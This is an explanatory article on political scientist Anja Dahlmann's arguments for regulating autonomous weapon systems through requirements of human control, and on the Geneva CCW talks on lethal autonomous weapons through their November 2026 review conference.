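# Anja Dahlmann on regulating autonomous weapons systems

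## Who is Anja Dahlmann, and what debate does she take part in?

Anja Dahlmann is a German political scientist who works on arms control and autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. She argues that law should regulate the human role in decisions to use force rather than a category of machine. In *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* (2023), a statement to a disarmament subcommittee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, she wrote that such rules would not cover technical specifications, ranges or the number of drones or tanks.

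### Career

According to her biography at IFSH, Dahlmann completed a master's degree in political science at the University of Göttingen in 2013 and also studied international and European law. IFSH is the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg. Before joining it, she worked at Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), a foreign policy think tank in Berlin. There she became principal researcher and later head of the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of experts who advised governments on possible rules. She also advised the German parliament and government.

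In October 2021 she became head of IFSH's Berlin office. IFSH said at the time that her job was to make its research known to politicians and the public in the capital, partly through confidential background talks. She has also been writing a doctoral thesis under Elvira Rosert on how norms develop in international relations, with autonomous weapons as the case. She contributes to the FCAS Forum, which Airbus and the Fraunhofer Institute run in connection with the Future Combat Air System, a European defence project. Her contacts therefore include weapons makers as well as advocates of restrictions.

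Dahlmann's current position is slightly unclear. In late November 2026, *The Berlin Office*, a page on IFSH's website, still listed her as head of the office. But IFSH's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, marks both her posts as paused, the research post since 11 March 2025, and gives no reason. In June 2026 the institute advertised for a permanent head of the Berlin office to start on 1 January 2027. The advert, *Leitung Berliner Büro / Transfer und Politikdialog (m/w/d)* (2026), does not mention Dahlmann, and someone else may well take over as head in January.

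### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Armed forces already use weapons that fire without a human order for each shot. Air defence systems on ships and around bases can run in an automatic mode. Once the crew switches the system on, radar detects an incoming missile, software compares its speed and course with a stored profile, and the system fires within seconds. Few things fly like a missile, so a crude profile works fairly well. *Preventive regulation of autonomous weapon systems* (Dahlmann and Dickow, 2019) treats this as the same principle as in autonomous weapons, applied in a simple, clearly structured setting. (Marcel Dickow was then head of SWP's international security division.) The weapons that worry diplomats would make the same kind of choice in complex, changing surroundings, such as a town with soldiers and residents in the same streets.

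A remotely controlled drone also has nobody on board, but a pilot watches the video feed, picks the target and releases the weapon over a data link. In *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* (2021), Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs describe human control as the central element that separates such aircraft from what diplomats call lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. An inspector could therefore look at two identical airframes and be unable to tell which is autonomous.

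Dahlmann and Dickow give several reasons why armed forces might let the pilot's role shrink. If the data link to a remotely controlled vehicle breaks, the crew usually has to abort the mission. More sensors and vehicles produce more data than people can process, so software filters it, and the operator gradually becomes a supervisor. Once one side has weapons that react faster than a human can, its opponents feel pressure to acquire them too.

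That drift makes the boundary hard to draw. An operator who presses the button may be choosing from a short list prepared by software, without being able to reconstruct how the software arrived at it. Dahlmann and Dickow therefore see little use in scales that run from "automated" through "semi-autonomous" to "autonomous", and ask instead which functions the machine takes over from a person. The debate centres on two of these, selecting a target and attacking it, which the International Committee of the Red Cross named the "critical functions". They think this approach still leaves some cases unclear, because one part of a networked weapon system may select the target while another fires.

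Definitions of autonomous weapons differ. In her 2023 statement, Dahlmann defined them functionally, as weapon systems that can independently select and engage targets. Government delegates have provisionally settled on a similar definition in their working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. But iPRAW's *Focus on National Regulations on LAWS and Military AI* (2021) reserved "LAWS" for weapon systems without *sufficient human control* over selection and engagement. An air defence battery in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon under the functional definition, but it is not one of the LAWS under the panel's definition if its crew has enough control over what it fires at. Calling a weapon "LAWS" in the panel's sense already implies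 that something is wrong with it, so a call to "ban LAWS" in that sense covers far fewer weapons than a reader with the functional definition in mind would assume.

### The law and the forum

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but existing law already covers their use. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds the people who plan and carry out attacks whatever weapon they choose. Three of its rules come up constantly:

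- **Distinction:** attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians.
- **Proportionality:** they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions:** they must do everything feasible to spare civilians, for example by verifying the target and by choosing a less harmful means of attack.

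Commanders can settle some of these questions before an attack, while others depend on what is happening at the moment of firing. Dahlmann told the Bundestag subcommittee that the point is to determine which decisions humans must make in which situation and where support from machines is useful. She does not think the rules need replacing.

States have argued about this mainly within the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The convention's bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, each on a particular subject, such as incendiary weapons or blinding lasers, and states decide which protocols to join. Rules on autonomous weapons could become another protocol. In *The Debate on a Regulation of LAWS*, a set of lecture slides from Vienna, Dahlmann (2024) gave a CCW protocol as her example of a treaty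 and listed a political declaration, a code of conduct and best practices as non-binding alternatives.

The 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection is enough to block a decision. This gives the major military powers a reason to take part, since nobody can outvote them, but years of work can produce very little agreed text.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that the talks began with informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the member states set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has held the discussions since 2017. The group is "open-ended", so every member state may attend. Despite the group's name, most participants are officials from foreign and defence ministries, sometimes accompanied by an outside specialist. The group cannot make law, and the member states would have to give it a new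 mandate before it could negotiate a treaty. Since 2023 its task has been to formulate elements of a possible "instrument", a word that leaves open whether the result would be binding. Delegates do not consider any part of their draft to have consensus until the whole draft does.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a UN preparatory committee. At their review conference that November, the member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the talks will continue until 2028. Other forums have become more prominent, but in *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (2025), the Stockholm International Peace Research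 Institute still judged the CCW to be the pre-eminent one.

The Geneva debate also covers only part of military AI. In her Vienna slides, Dahlmann described it as focused on the weapon platform and its life cycle, and placed cyber operations, AI as such and decision-support systems outside it. Software that proposes targets to an officer therefore falls largely outside the talks, though it directly affects how much the officer really decides. Five years before those slides, she and Dickow had wanted any regulation to take account of assistance systems because they blur the line between human and machine decisions.

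### iPRAW, and whose views are whose

iPRAW began in March 2017, the year the GGE first met, and its organisers planned to end it in June 2022. SWP ran it. The members came from different countries and from natural science, engineering, law, ethics, political science and military operational analysis. They set out to give the GGE information and advice on what a regulation might contain, but had no official role in the talks.

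The panel's members met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it or who else was there. The panel also banned photographs and recordings. Members tried to reach consensus before publishing recommendations. A steering group handled press questions about the panel's official positions, but each member was free to give personal views.

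Many of the panel's reports have titles beginning "Focus on". The first, in August 2017, covered the technology and its applications, and *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017) followed later that year. iPRAW's *Concluding Report* (2018) brought together the panel's advice to the member states, and further studies followed. For the 2021 report on national regulations, members compared the United States, Russia, China, Japan, and Germany together with the European Union, and found that few rules anywhere addressed LAWS directly. iPRAW did name the people who researched each country for this report: Vadim Kozyulin, Heigo Sato, Binxin Zhang and Lydia Wachs. Dahlmann is not among them, although she headed the project.

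The German Foreign Office paid for the panel and, with the defence ministry, draws up Germany's position in the CCW, so one of the governments negotiating there was funding advice to all of them. iPRAW called itself independent and stated that its findings did not reflect the official position of the German government or any other. There is no sign that the ministry dictated conclusions. Still, a funder can have influence by choosing which question to fund, and Germany had already said it favoured outlawing weapons without human control. While the panel existed, Dahlmann and Dickow criticised the government in their own SWP paper for not having defined the human control it was calling for. But they were urging it to go further with a policy it had already chosen, so this is fairly weak evidence of how the panel would have handled a real disagreement with its funder.

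It is safest to credit iPRAW's recommendations to the panel, and to Dahlmann only where she repeats them under her own name. A text that a diverse group has agreed on may be a compromise, and under the Chatham House Rule, readers can't tell who gave way on what. According to IFSH's publication list, Dahlmann edited the panel's best-known set of proposals, the 2021 *Building Blocks for a Regulation on LAWS and Human Control*. An editor has a large say in how a report reads but doesn't necessarily hold every view in it. Even when Dahlmann presents the recommendations herself, she sometimes does so without clearly endorsing them. In Vienna, she presented a mix of binding general rules and softer detailed ones, referred her audience to the *Building Blocks*, and headed the slide "One Option".

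Her co-authored work needs similar care. Besides the papers with Dickow and with Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs, it includes a 2015 proposal for assessing the risks of autonomy in weapons, written with four colleagues, and a 2026 article on public opinion in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, written with three. Her solo publications are fewer and include a 2022 book chapter on drones and LAWS and the 2023 statement to the Bundestag subcommittee. In a footnote to that statement, Dahlmann wrote that the positions were her own and should not be attributed to IFSH or any other organisation.

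## What does she mean by human control, and why does she want it required?

In 2015 Dahlmann was still trying to measure the weapon rather than the human role. In *First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems*, Dickow, Dahlmann and colleagues (2015) proposed a formula that gives any weapon a risk score, so that governments could agree on a maximum score. They defined risk as a combination of how little control people keep over the weapon and how much military power it has.

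### From scoring the weapon to describing the human role

MARA uses fourteen characteristics, each scored from 1 to 10. They include range, speed, kill radius, sensor coverage and the encryption of the data link. Human control is one of them, and there 1 means a fully piloted machine and 10 means that nobody can interfere at all. The formula is:

MARA = S + n × (H + N + M)

S is the sum of all fourteen scores. H (human control), N (the ability to navigate its surroundings) and M (how abstract an order the weapon can carry out) count extra because the authors considered them the most important for autonomy. They set the weight n to 1, which makes 170 the highest possible score. As a starting point, they suggested that any weapon scoring 50% or more deserved a closer look, and called this threshold "as simple as it is arbitrary". They tried the formula on eleven cases, estimating many of the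 values because the real figures were secret. Four of the results show how it behaves:

| Weapon | Human control (10 = none) | MARA score | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLASS, a projected autonomous combat aircraft for carriers | 8 | 107 | 62.9% |
| Eurofighter, a piloted fighter jet | 1 | 83 | 48.8% |
| Phalanx, a ship's gun with an automatic mode | 9 | 61 | 35.9% |
| Anti-personnel mine | 10 | 42 | 24.7% |

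The Eurofighter has a pilot on board but still comes within two points of the threshold, while Phalanx, which can fire on its own, falls well short of it. Human control contributes at most 20 of the 170 points, so speed, range and a long-distance data link can easily outweigh it. The jet and the mine were included only as test cases, with the caveat that the mine's low score did not make it harmless. Still, a scale that puts a banned mine at the bottom and a piloted jet near the limit doesn't capture what most people find troubling about autonomous weapons. It may better indicate how much a weapon could upset the military balance.

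Dahlmann moved away from this approach gradually. In 2019, Dahlmann and Dickow still thought that range, speed, operating time and armament might matter for arms races and escalation, but their argument now centred on human control. Two years later, Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs argued that states could not define these weapons as a category the way they had defined cluster munitions. Engineers can build autonomous functions into very different platforms or spread them across a network, and a definition based on today's technology would soon be out of date. They wrote that the influence a person has when using the weapon matters most for a legal or ethical judgement.

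### What the human must know and be able to do

Dahlmann uses iPRAW's concept of control, which requires that at least one person understands the situation and can intervene. Both conditions must be met by design and in use. At an event during the GGE's April 2018 meeting, Dickow explained that control by design consists of technical features, such as the interface, while control in use consists of procedures (Digital Watch, *The human role in LAWS*, 2018). For example, a screen can be designed to show the operator the target area live, but it helps little if the operator is watching ten other screens. An abort button is useful only if the operator has the time, training and authority to press it.

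In a 2019 statement to the GGE, iPRAW said that situational understanding requires the operator to monitor both the surroundings and the weapon. Civilians may arrive, or a soldier may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and the law then protects that soldier from attack. The operator also has to notice a malfunction or a hack before it leads to disaster. The interface must show why the system produced a particular result, though nobody needs to understand the software line by line. If something fails, the system must stop using force at once, make clear what the operator needs to do, and leave enough time to respond.

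Other specialists were asking for something similar. ICRC (2019), a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so as conditions for supervising an autonomous system. Peter Asaro, speaking for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars, welcomed iPRAW's distinction between design and use. He added that ultimate responsibility lies in the specific context in which someone uses force.

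These requirements apply throughout the targeting cycle, the sequence that armed forces follow in an attack. Dahlmann and Dickow describe the US version for targets that come up during an operation:

1. **Find:** search an area for objects that meet initial criteria.
2. **Fix:** identify, locate and prioritise a target.
3. **Track:** follow it.
4. **Target:** decide on the desired effect and the weapon, and get legal approval.
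5. **Engage:** strike.
6. **Assess:** review the effects.

Engineers settle control by design first. Control in use then starts with political and military planning and continues through the attack. In the first three steps, the operator mainly needs to understand what the sensors have detected and why the software has classified it as a target. Between approval and strike, the option to intervene becomes critical because a lawful target can become unlawful within seconds.

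Autonomous functions lengthen that interval. Dahlmann explained why this matters legally in a short note under her own name, which drew on iPRAW's *Focus on Human Control* (2019) and appeared in *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published by FUNAG, a Brazilian government foundation. If a weapon searches for its own targets, the last necessary human decision may come very early in the operation. The commander then approves a class of targets rather than a particular one, and the assessment of civilian harm may be out of date by the time the weapon fires.

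It also matters when an attack legally begins. Dahlmann wrote that distinction and proportionality are firm duties during planning, but that during an attack they depend to some extent on what is feasible. If the attack begins at launch, hours of searching could fall under that looser standard. She therefore treated the final human decision on selection and engagement, rather than the launch, as the most relevant point.

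### How much control is enough?

iPRAW's 2019 statement compares two weapon systems that both select and engage targets without human intervention. One intercepts incoming munitions. The other does the same and also fires back at the place they came from. For interception, the panel thought that good design and continued supervision after activation could provide meaningful human control. For the counterattack, someone has to understand the situation at the source of the fire and make a legal judgement before the weapon shoots. A mortar shell in flight has nobody inside it, but the crew that fired it may be standing next to a block of flats, or may already have left.

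Under a definition based on function, the two systems are the same, so the definition cannot explain why only one needs a human decision. The panel concluded that arguing over where automation ends and autonomy begins risked distracting the GGE. The example also suggests that a single weapon may need different rules for different tasks. It might intercept automatically but require a human decision before any return fire.

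The 2021 SWP paper turns this into three factors:

- **Attack parameters:** what the weapon may attack and for how long.
- **Target environment:** what surrounds the target, in particular whether civilians do.
- **Human-machine interaction:** how closely people supervise the weapon and what they can change.

The factors depend on one another. If a weapon operates for days over a large area where an attack could harm civilians, people need to supervise it closely so they can react to unexpected events and revise their legal assessment. UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, said that almost the same three kinds of control were widely accepted.

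The authors think a system that shoots down missiles on the open sea probably needs less supervision than a land weapon meant to stop combatants from crossing a border, because it has a narrow type of target and few civilians are nearby. The border weapon would have to tell combatants from refugees, smugglers and farmers, and recognize when a combatant surrenders. MANTIS, a German air defence gun that protects bases against rockets, artillery and mortar fire, is more like the system at sea. The authors class it as an autonomous weapon but conclude that in many contexts it is under sufficient human control, even when it operates without human intervention.

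That verdict is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the same paper, which adopts the Red Cross's functional definition of an autonomous weapon and infers that such a weapon is without human control over the critical functions. If so, MANTIS could not be both autonomous and sufficiently controlled. The contradiction seems to arise because the paper uses "control" both for intervening during an attack and for having enough influence overall, including through decisions made beforehand. Nobody intervenes when MANTIS fires automatically, but people have already decided what it may shoot at and where. The functional definition that Dahlmann used in 2023 avoids the problem because it doesn't mention control, though someone still has to judge how much control is "sufficient".

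Some specialists would judge air defence more harshly. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* require a commander to have full awareness of the target area when starting a specific attack, and reject any weapon that is autonomous in the critical functions. The guidelines note that American Patriot air defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Bode and Watts (2021) also drew lessons for the debate from air defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control*, and the title suggests they found human control of those systems less than meaningful. These objections don't show that MANTIS is unacceptable, but they make "in many contexts" an important qualification, because defending a base under an empty sky is different from defending one with friendly or civilian aircraft overhead.

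Another complaint is that the standard is too vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) agreed that focusing on control avoids the dispute over autonomy and automation, but thought that much remained to be settled about what makes control "meaningful". The University of Bonn's *Scenarios of Interaction* adds that the phrase calms public debate even though its criteria often remain unclear. Dahlmann accepted part of this in her Rio note. She did not expect one level of control to suit every weapon and situation, and wanted general requirements that states would then specify for each case. That is reasonable, but it leaves states a lot of room to set lenient requirements for their own weapons.

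### Boxed autonomy

At the 2018 event, Dahlmann presented what she called "boxed autonomy", the arrangement with the least human control on iPRAW's spectrum. People gather information and set up safeguards in advance, and limit where and when the weapon can operate. Nobody needs an up-to-date understanding of the situation while it runs. If the machine detects a problem, it follows a predefined routine.

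iPRAW warned the GGE in 2019 that such limits may reduce the harm a weapon does inside the box but do not make the system itself more predictable. Suppose that recognition software sometimes mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle. It is just as likely to misread a given tractor in an area of one square kilometre as in an area of a hundred, though it will probably meet fewer tractors in the smaller one. A commander who knows that the area contains no tractors can predict the outcome better, but only until a farmer drives in. Dahlmann and Dickow thought that the Geneva talks had neglected this danger. People generalised from simple settings without humans present, and overlooked that the surroundings or the enemy's tactics might change.

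### Four reasons, and the replies to them

Dahlmann's legal argument starts from the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. With Dickow, she argued that these rules are abstract and depend on context, so translating them into rules for a machine is difficult and perhaps impossible. The 2021 paper says more bluntly that, in changing situations, the legal judgements require an understanding of context that machines do not have. Better software could weaken that claim, but it would not affect Dahlmann and Dickow's second argument, which is that the law addresses human beings, so a human would still have to make the decision even if a machine could apply the rules correctly.

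The United States rejects "human control" and prefers "appropriate human judgment". According to the 2021 paper, the American priority is that the commander's intention takes effect on the battlefield, which autonomous functions may help with and direct manual control may hinder. Part of this disagreement is about words, because iPRAW does not ask for constant manual control either. iPRAW's *Focus on the Human-Machine Relations in LAWS* (2018) also required control to reflect the operator's intention, so that someone is legally and ethically answerable for what follows. But there is also a real difference in emphasis, since the 2021 paper reports that the United States looks mainly at the effects of a strike, while Germany and others want closer regulation of the decision that leads to it.

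CNA (2018), a report by an American research organisation that drew on recent US operations, recommended that the CCW talks focus on outcomes instead of processes such as human control. This is a serious objection, because if a weapon with less human control reliably harmed fewer civilians, insisting on more control would lead to more deaths. iPRAW replied that "precision" means hitting a target that someone has already chosen, and is little evidence that the target was the right one. The panel asked states for examples of autonomy improving target selection itself. It also suggested that automation and human control can go together, since better sensors give the operator more frequent updates and more time to step in. The distinction between precision and target selection is a good one, but iPRAW's statement contains no data of its own, so it does not show that more human control leads to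 better selection.

Dahlmann's second reason is accountability. In her 2023 statement, she argued that a norm of human control makes it possible to attribute decisions legally and ethically and to hold people responsible. Some lawyers reply that there is no accountability gap, because commanders are already responsible for the lawfulness of any attack they order, whatever the weapon. Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs answered that responsibility makes sense only if the commander can foresee what the weapon will do. That seems right, but it does not prove that someone has to watch every attack. A commander might be able to foresee well enough what a simple, well-tested weapon will do in an empty area. With an unpredictable weapon, the commander would need to know very well what was in the area, even if it was small.

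The argument from human dignity goes further. Dahlmann and Dickow held that a person who decides to kill must understand that they are taking a life. A machine does not understand mortality or the value of life, so the person it selects becomes a mere object, a data point. Dahlmann and Dickow applied this argument to soldiers as well as civilians and thought no technical improvement could solve the problem. The 2021 paper also presents the opposing view, that results are what count and a violation of dignity could be justified if it saved many lives. Its three authors did not try to refute this, but noted that German courts tend to take the stricter view. They concluded that autonomous weapons would probably not be an option for the German armed forces if one follows the stricter view and assumes that excessive automation of target selection violates dignity.

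If the 2019 argument is right, no context makes it acceptable for a machine to select a person to kill. But the 2021 standard of control varies with context, and in the border example a weapon aimed at combatants needs closer supervision but is not ruled out. The two positions are consistent if machines may never select people and the 2021 standard applies only to weapons that fire at objects. MANTIS would pass this test when it fires at mortar shells. Tanks and crewed aircraft would be harder cases, because software that selects the vehicle also selects the people in it.

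"Closer supervision" at the border could also mean that a human confirms each person as a target, and so makes the selection. The 2021 paper does not specify this. It also refers to *excessive* automation, which makes dignity sound more like a matter of degree than it did in Dahlmann and Dickow's earlier work. It isn't clear whether Dahlmann changed her mind or whether this was what the three authors could agree on.

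Her last main reason is the risk of escalation. Dahlmann and Dickow argued that as weapons act faster and learning software makes them less predictable, people have less chance to correct a misjudgement in a crisis. Human control at certain points in the targeting cycle would slow things down. But speed is one of the things armed forces want. The 2021 paper acknowledged that a country which insists on human control might face an attacker that does not, though it maintained that legal and ethical limits would still apply. The case for slowing things down is therefore much stronger if rivals accept similar limits.

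Dahlmann and Dickow also worried that unmanned weapons make military action politically easier. They pointed out that remotely piloted drones had enabled operations that would not have taken place with manned aircraft. Requiring human control would do little about this problem, since those drones already had human pilots.

### Software that only gives advice

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini see the human operator's role as the crucial difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support software, which leaves the attack to a human. Dahlmann is concerned that this role can become nominal. The 2021 paper warns that several assistance systems, each unproblematic by itself, can combine with automated steps in target selection and gradually erode human control. For example, one program might filter the drone footage, another rank the suspicious vehicles and a third recommend a weapon. An officer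 would still approve the strike, but would have no practical way to check what the software left out.

The campaign group Article 36, which coined "meaningful human control", does not consider such approval sufficient if the officer sees only automatically filtered information. Critics answer that this demands too much, because commanders already receive a great deal of filtered information. Dahlmann and her two co-authors took the criticism seriously but did not think it invalidated the concept. They did not want to restrict technical support as long as human understanding played a large enough part in the use of the weapon. Dahlmann and Dickow had treated the problem as one of responsibility, since it is doubtful whether a decision is really people's own if they cannot control how the filter shapes what they see. They called for better training, and expected that armed forces might need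 more highly qualified operators or have to pass difficult decisions up the hierarchy.

The same concern applies to nuclear weapons, on which Dahlmann has said less. At a German Foreign Office conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction, she moderated the nuclear discussion and summarised it in the closing panel. IFSH reports that she saw possible benefits for military decisions and verifying disarmament, but also a risk of escalation, because AI speeds up warfare and can reduce human influence when errors occur. She considered political declarations on responsible use a start that needed further work. These may not all be her own conclusions, since she was summarising a debate. She also helped organise an event in Geneva on AI and nuclear decision-making, which IFSH's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes, but others gave the talks.

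In March 2025 the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) found that no governance framework dealt specifically with AI in nuclear weapons, and that existing initiatives mostly tried to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. That may not be enough. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in the information they rely on. A president could make the launch decision personally but base it on a warning that nobody had properly checked.

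## How has she judged the Geneva talks, and what rules does she propose?

By early 2019, diplomats had met six times in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons and still disagreed about whether the weapons needed rules of their own. Dahlmann and Dickow sorted the debate into three disputes: whether to regulate the weapons, how to define them, and what criterion a rule should use.

### The three disputes of 2019

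Many governments were sceptical of regulation or opposed it. Others wanted a ban that covered development as well as use. Because much of the technology comes from civilian robotics, Dahlmann and Dickow thought a ban on development might hinder civilian work. They found it more practical to restrict how armed forces use the weapons, and accepted that this would leave some uses legal. They mentioned national moratoriums and a joint political declaration as weaker options until states agreed on something comprehensive.

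Delegates had trouble defining every part of the phrase "lethal autonomous weapon system", especially "autonomous". A broad definition would include air defence systems that armed forces already own, and most CCW members, including Germany, did not want to risk banning those. A cut-off date could exempt older systems, but a software update can give an exempt system more autonomy, and it was unclear whether the exemption would still apply. Inspectors would also have trouble checking for such updates.

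"Meaningful human control" caught on as a criterion partly because delegates who cannot agree on what makes a machine autonomous may still agree on what its operator has to know and be able to change. The United States objected to the term and still does. The dispute over how much autonomy to allow partly returned as a dispute over how much control to require, though that question is closer to what the law of armed conflict requires of commanders.

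### Why a ban like the one on cluster munitions does not fit

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which entered into force in 2010, was an attractive model for campaigners. It bans a physical object, a munition that scatters explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, so an inspector can open the casing to check and a government can destroy its stock.

Dahlmann and her two co-authors argued in 2021 that autonomous weapons are not a distinct category of weapon. The same drone might need an operator's confirmation before each strike one day and, after a change of settings, attack without it the next. Removing its autonomy may only require changing a line in a configuration file, with no hardware to dismantle.

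The harm from autonomous weapons also depends more on circumstances than the harm from cluster munitions, which often leave unexploded submunitions that endanger civilians long after the attack. An autonomous weapon may endanger no civilians at sea but many in a town, and a list of forbidden hardware cannot reflect that difference.

Even so, Dahlmann has not opposed prohibition as such. In 2019, she and Dickow called a global ban on LAWS "as systems without human control" an ethical and legal imperative. Such a ban amounts to a legal requirement of human control, since both forbid using force without it.

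Under this approach, a state keeps the weapon and has to honour its promise of human control in every attack, including when it is losing. This is a drawback compared with destroying cluster munitions, which a state cannot then use in the next war without rebuilding its stock.

### Binding principles, adjustable details

iPRAW's *Building Blocks for a Regulation of LAWS and Human Control* (2021) set out the panel's recommendations in three blocks: the challenges that a regulation should address, the human element at its core, and the elements of the regulation itself. When Dahlmann drew on the report in Vienna in April 2024, she divided the rules by legal force. General rules would go into binding law and specifications into "soft law", meaning documents that guide states without obliging them. The package on her slide included guiding principles, requirements for design, development and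 use, measures for transparency or verification, and reviews with an advisory board.

A CCW protocol could, for instance, require that a person understands the situation and can intervene during an attack. A separate handbook could suggest how long a loitering munition may search over farmland before someone has to renew its approval, or what an operator's screen should show. If sensors improved, or an accident exposed a bad assumption, experts could revise the handbook without reopening the protocol, which would take years and give every member another chance to block.

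The weakness is that much of what matters would be in the handbook. Two governments could ratify the same duty of "sufficient" control and both would say that they complied, even if one asked an officer to confirm every target and the other approved an area once a day. An advisory board might expose the difference, but only if armed forces told it how their interfaces and procedures work, which they usually treat as secret. The binding part would therefore need some minimum content, such as a duty to update the legal assessment when the situation changes. Otherwise the arrangement would come close to the political declaration that Dahlmann and Dickow had criticised for leaving many important decisions to individual states.

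### The two-tier alternative

Germany and France chose a different structure. Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describe a definition that France presented in 2021 with German support. Under this definition, fully autonomous lethal weapons can select and attack a target without human intervention and can also change their own strategic mission. The two governments wanted to prohibit these entirely and have states regulate partially autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets within a framework that human operators have set. In July 2022, Germany and France co-sponsored a paper in Geneva proposing this two-tier approach.

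The two designs are compatible because the two-tier paper divides weapons into forbidden and permitted ones, while Dahlmann's Vienna slide divides rules into binding and non-binding ones. A protocol could prohibit one group of weapons, set general duties for the rest and leave the details to a handbook.

They differ in which tier has to deal with the difficult questions. Under the 2021 definition, the upper tier is very small, since few armed forces would want a weapon that rewrites its own mission. Hoffberger-Pippan and her co-authors doubted that China really wanted regulation, because China would count only systems that can change or expand their mission by themselves. The same doubt could apply to the Franco-German ban. MANTIS, the air defence gun, would be in the lower tier, and so would a border weapon that selects people by itself within preset limits. Whether that border weapon is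 acceptable depends entirely on the lower tier's rules on human control, the question Dahlmann starts with.

A two-tier approach does have a diplomatic advantage. A government can announce that it has banned "killer robots" while keeping its air defences, and others can join the ban before agreeing how much control is enough. The danger is that they then never settle that question.

### Her forecasts and what happened

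In 2019, Dahlmann and Dickow considered a protocol with a binding ban unlikely, because only 28 states had called for one and the consensus rule let opponents block it. Nearly eight years later, there is still no protocol.

Dahlmann and her co-authors expected a compromise, perhaps a political declaration setting out principles such as human control. The member states adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019 but did not follow them with such a declaration. The closest equivalent is the report the GGE adopted in September 2026, which is also non-binding and came much later than the co-authors had hoped.

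Dahlmann and Dickow wrote that the process could move outside the UN, as it had for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, if states reached no agreement within one or two years. It has stayed inside the UN. The General Assembly took up the subject in December 2023 with a resolution that passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and delegates held informal consultations in New York in May 2025. This second UN track has run alongside the Geneva talks without replacing them. Because Dahlmann and Dickow said only that the process "could" move, they were not strictly wrong, but they seem to have underestimated how long diplomats would keep meeting without a result.

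In July 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues also thought it very likely that states would declare the GGE a failure that month. The group continued and got a new mandate the following year.

Dahlmann and Dickow's prediction about which states would resist regulation has held up best. They saw a divide between states that were able and willing to build these weapons and states that were unable to, and they named the United States, South Korea, Israel and Russia as opponents of a ban. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules at the review conference in November 2026.

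By April 2024, Dahlmann saw a good deal of common ground on content. In her Vienna slides, she listed the points delegations shared: some form of regulation, compliance with international law, attention to ethics, and a central human role from design to use. She also marked a time when the group had failed to agree on a report and almost lost its mandate. She noted that the reports differed from the discussions, presumably because a report can contain only what nobody objects to.

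### Where the talks stand

The GGE's final report shows the same gap. It describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. According to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026), diplomats and arms control experts saw it as the most substantial progress in more than a decade. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the text did not fully reflect the progress made during the talks, but still considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", which is a fair worry about any text that Russia, the United States and Austria can all accept.

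Support for a treaty has grown a lot since 2019, though the counts measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from a monitor linked to the campaign against these weapons, gives the following figures:

- 130 states had at some point expressed general support for a legally binding instrument.
- 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. Of these, 70 belonged to the CCW, which is a majority of its 128 members.
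- Among the 26 countries that spoke most in the March 2026 session, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position.

The 76 states endorsed drafts from between May 2025 and the start of the last session, so the figure doesn't show how many were satisfied with the final version. "A binding instrument" could also mean regulation with no ban, so the rise from 28 to 130 can't be read as growth in support for a ban.

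Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That was not enough, because decisions required consensus. Farge reports that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and that delegates argued for hours on the last night over a few words.

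One of those words was "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, explained in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries objected to it, and the members settled on "elaborate". They will spend the next two years elaborating an international instrument and have left open whether it will be binding. Thöni expected the work to clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to forbid and which they can only regulate, so the two-tier idea remains part of the talks.

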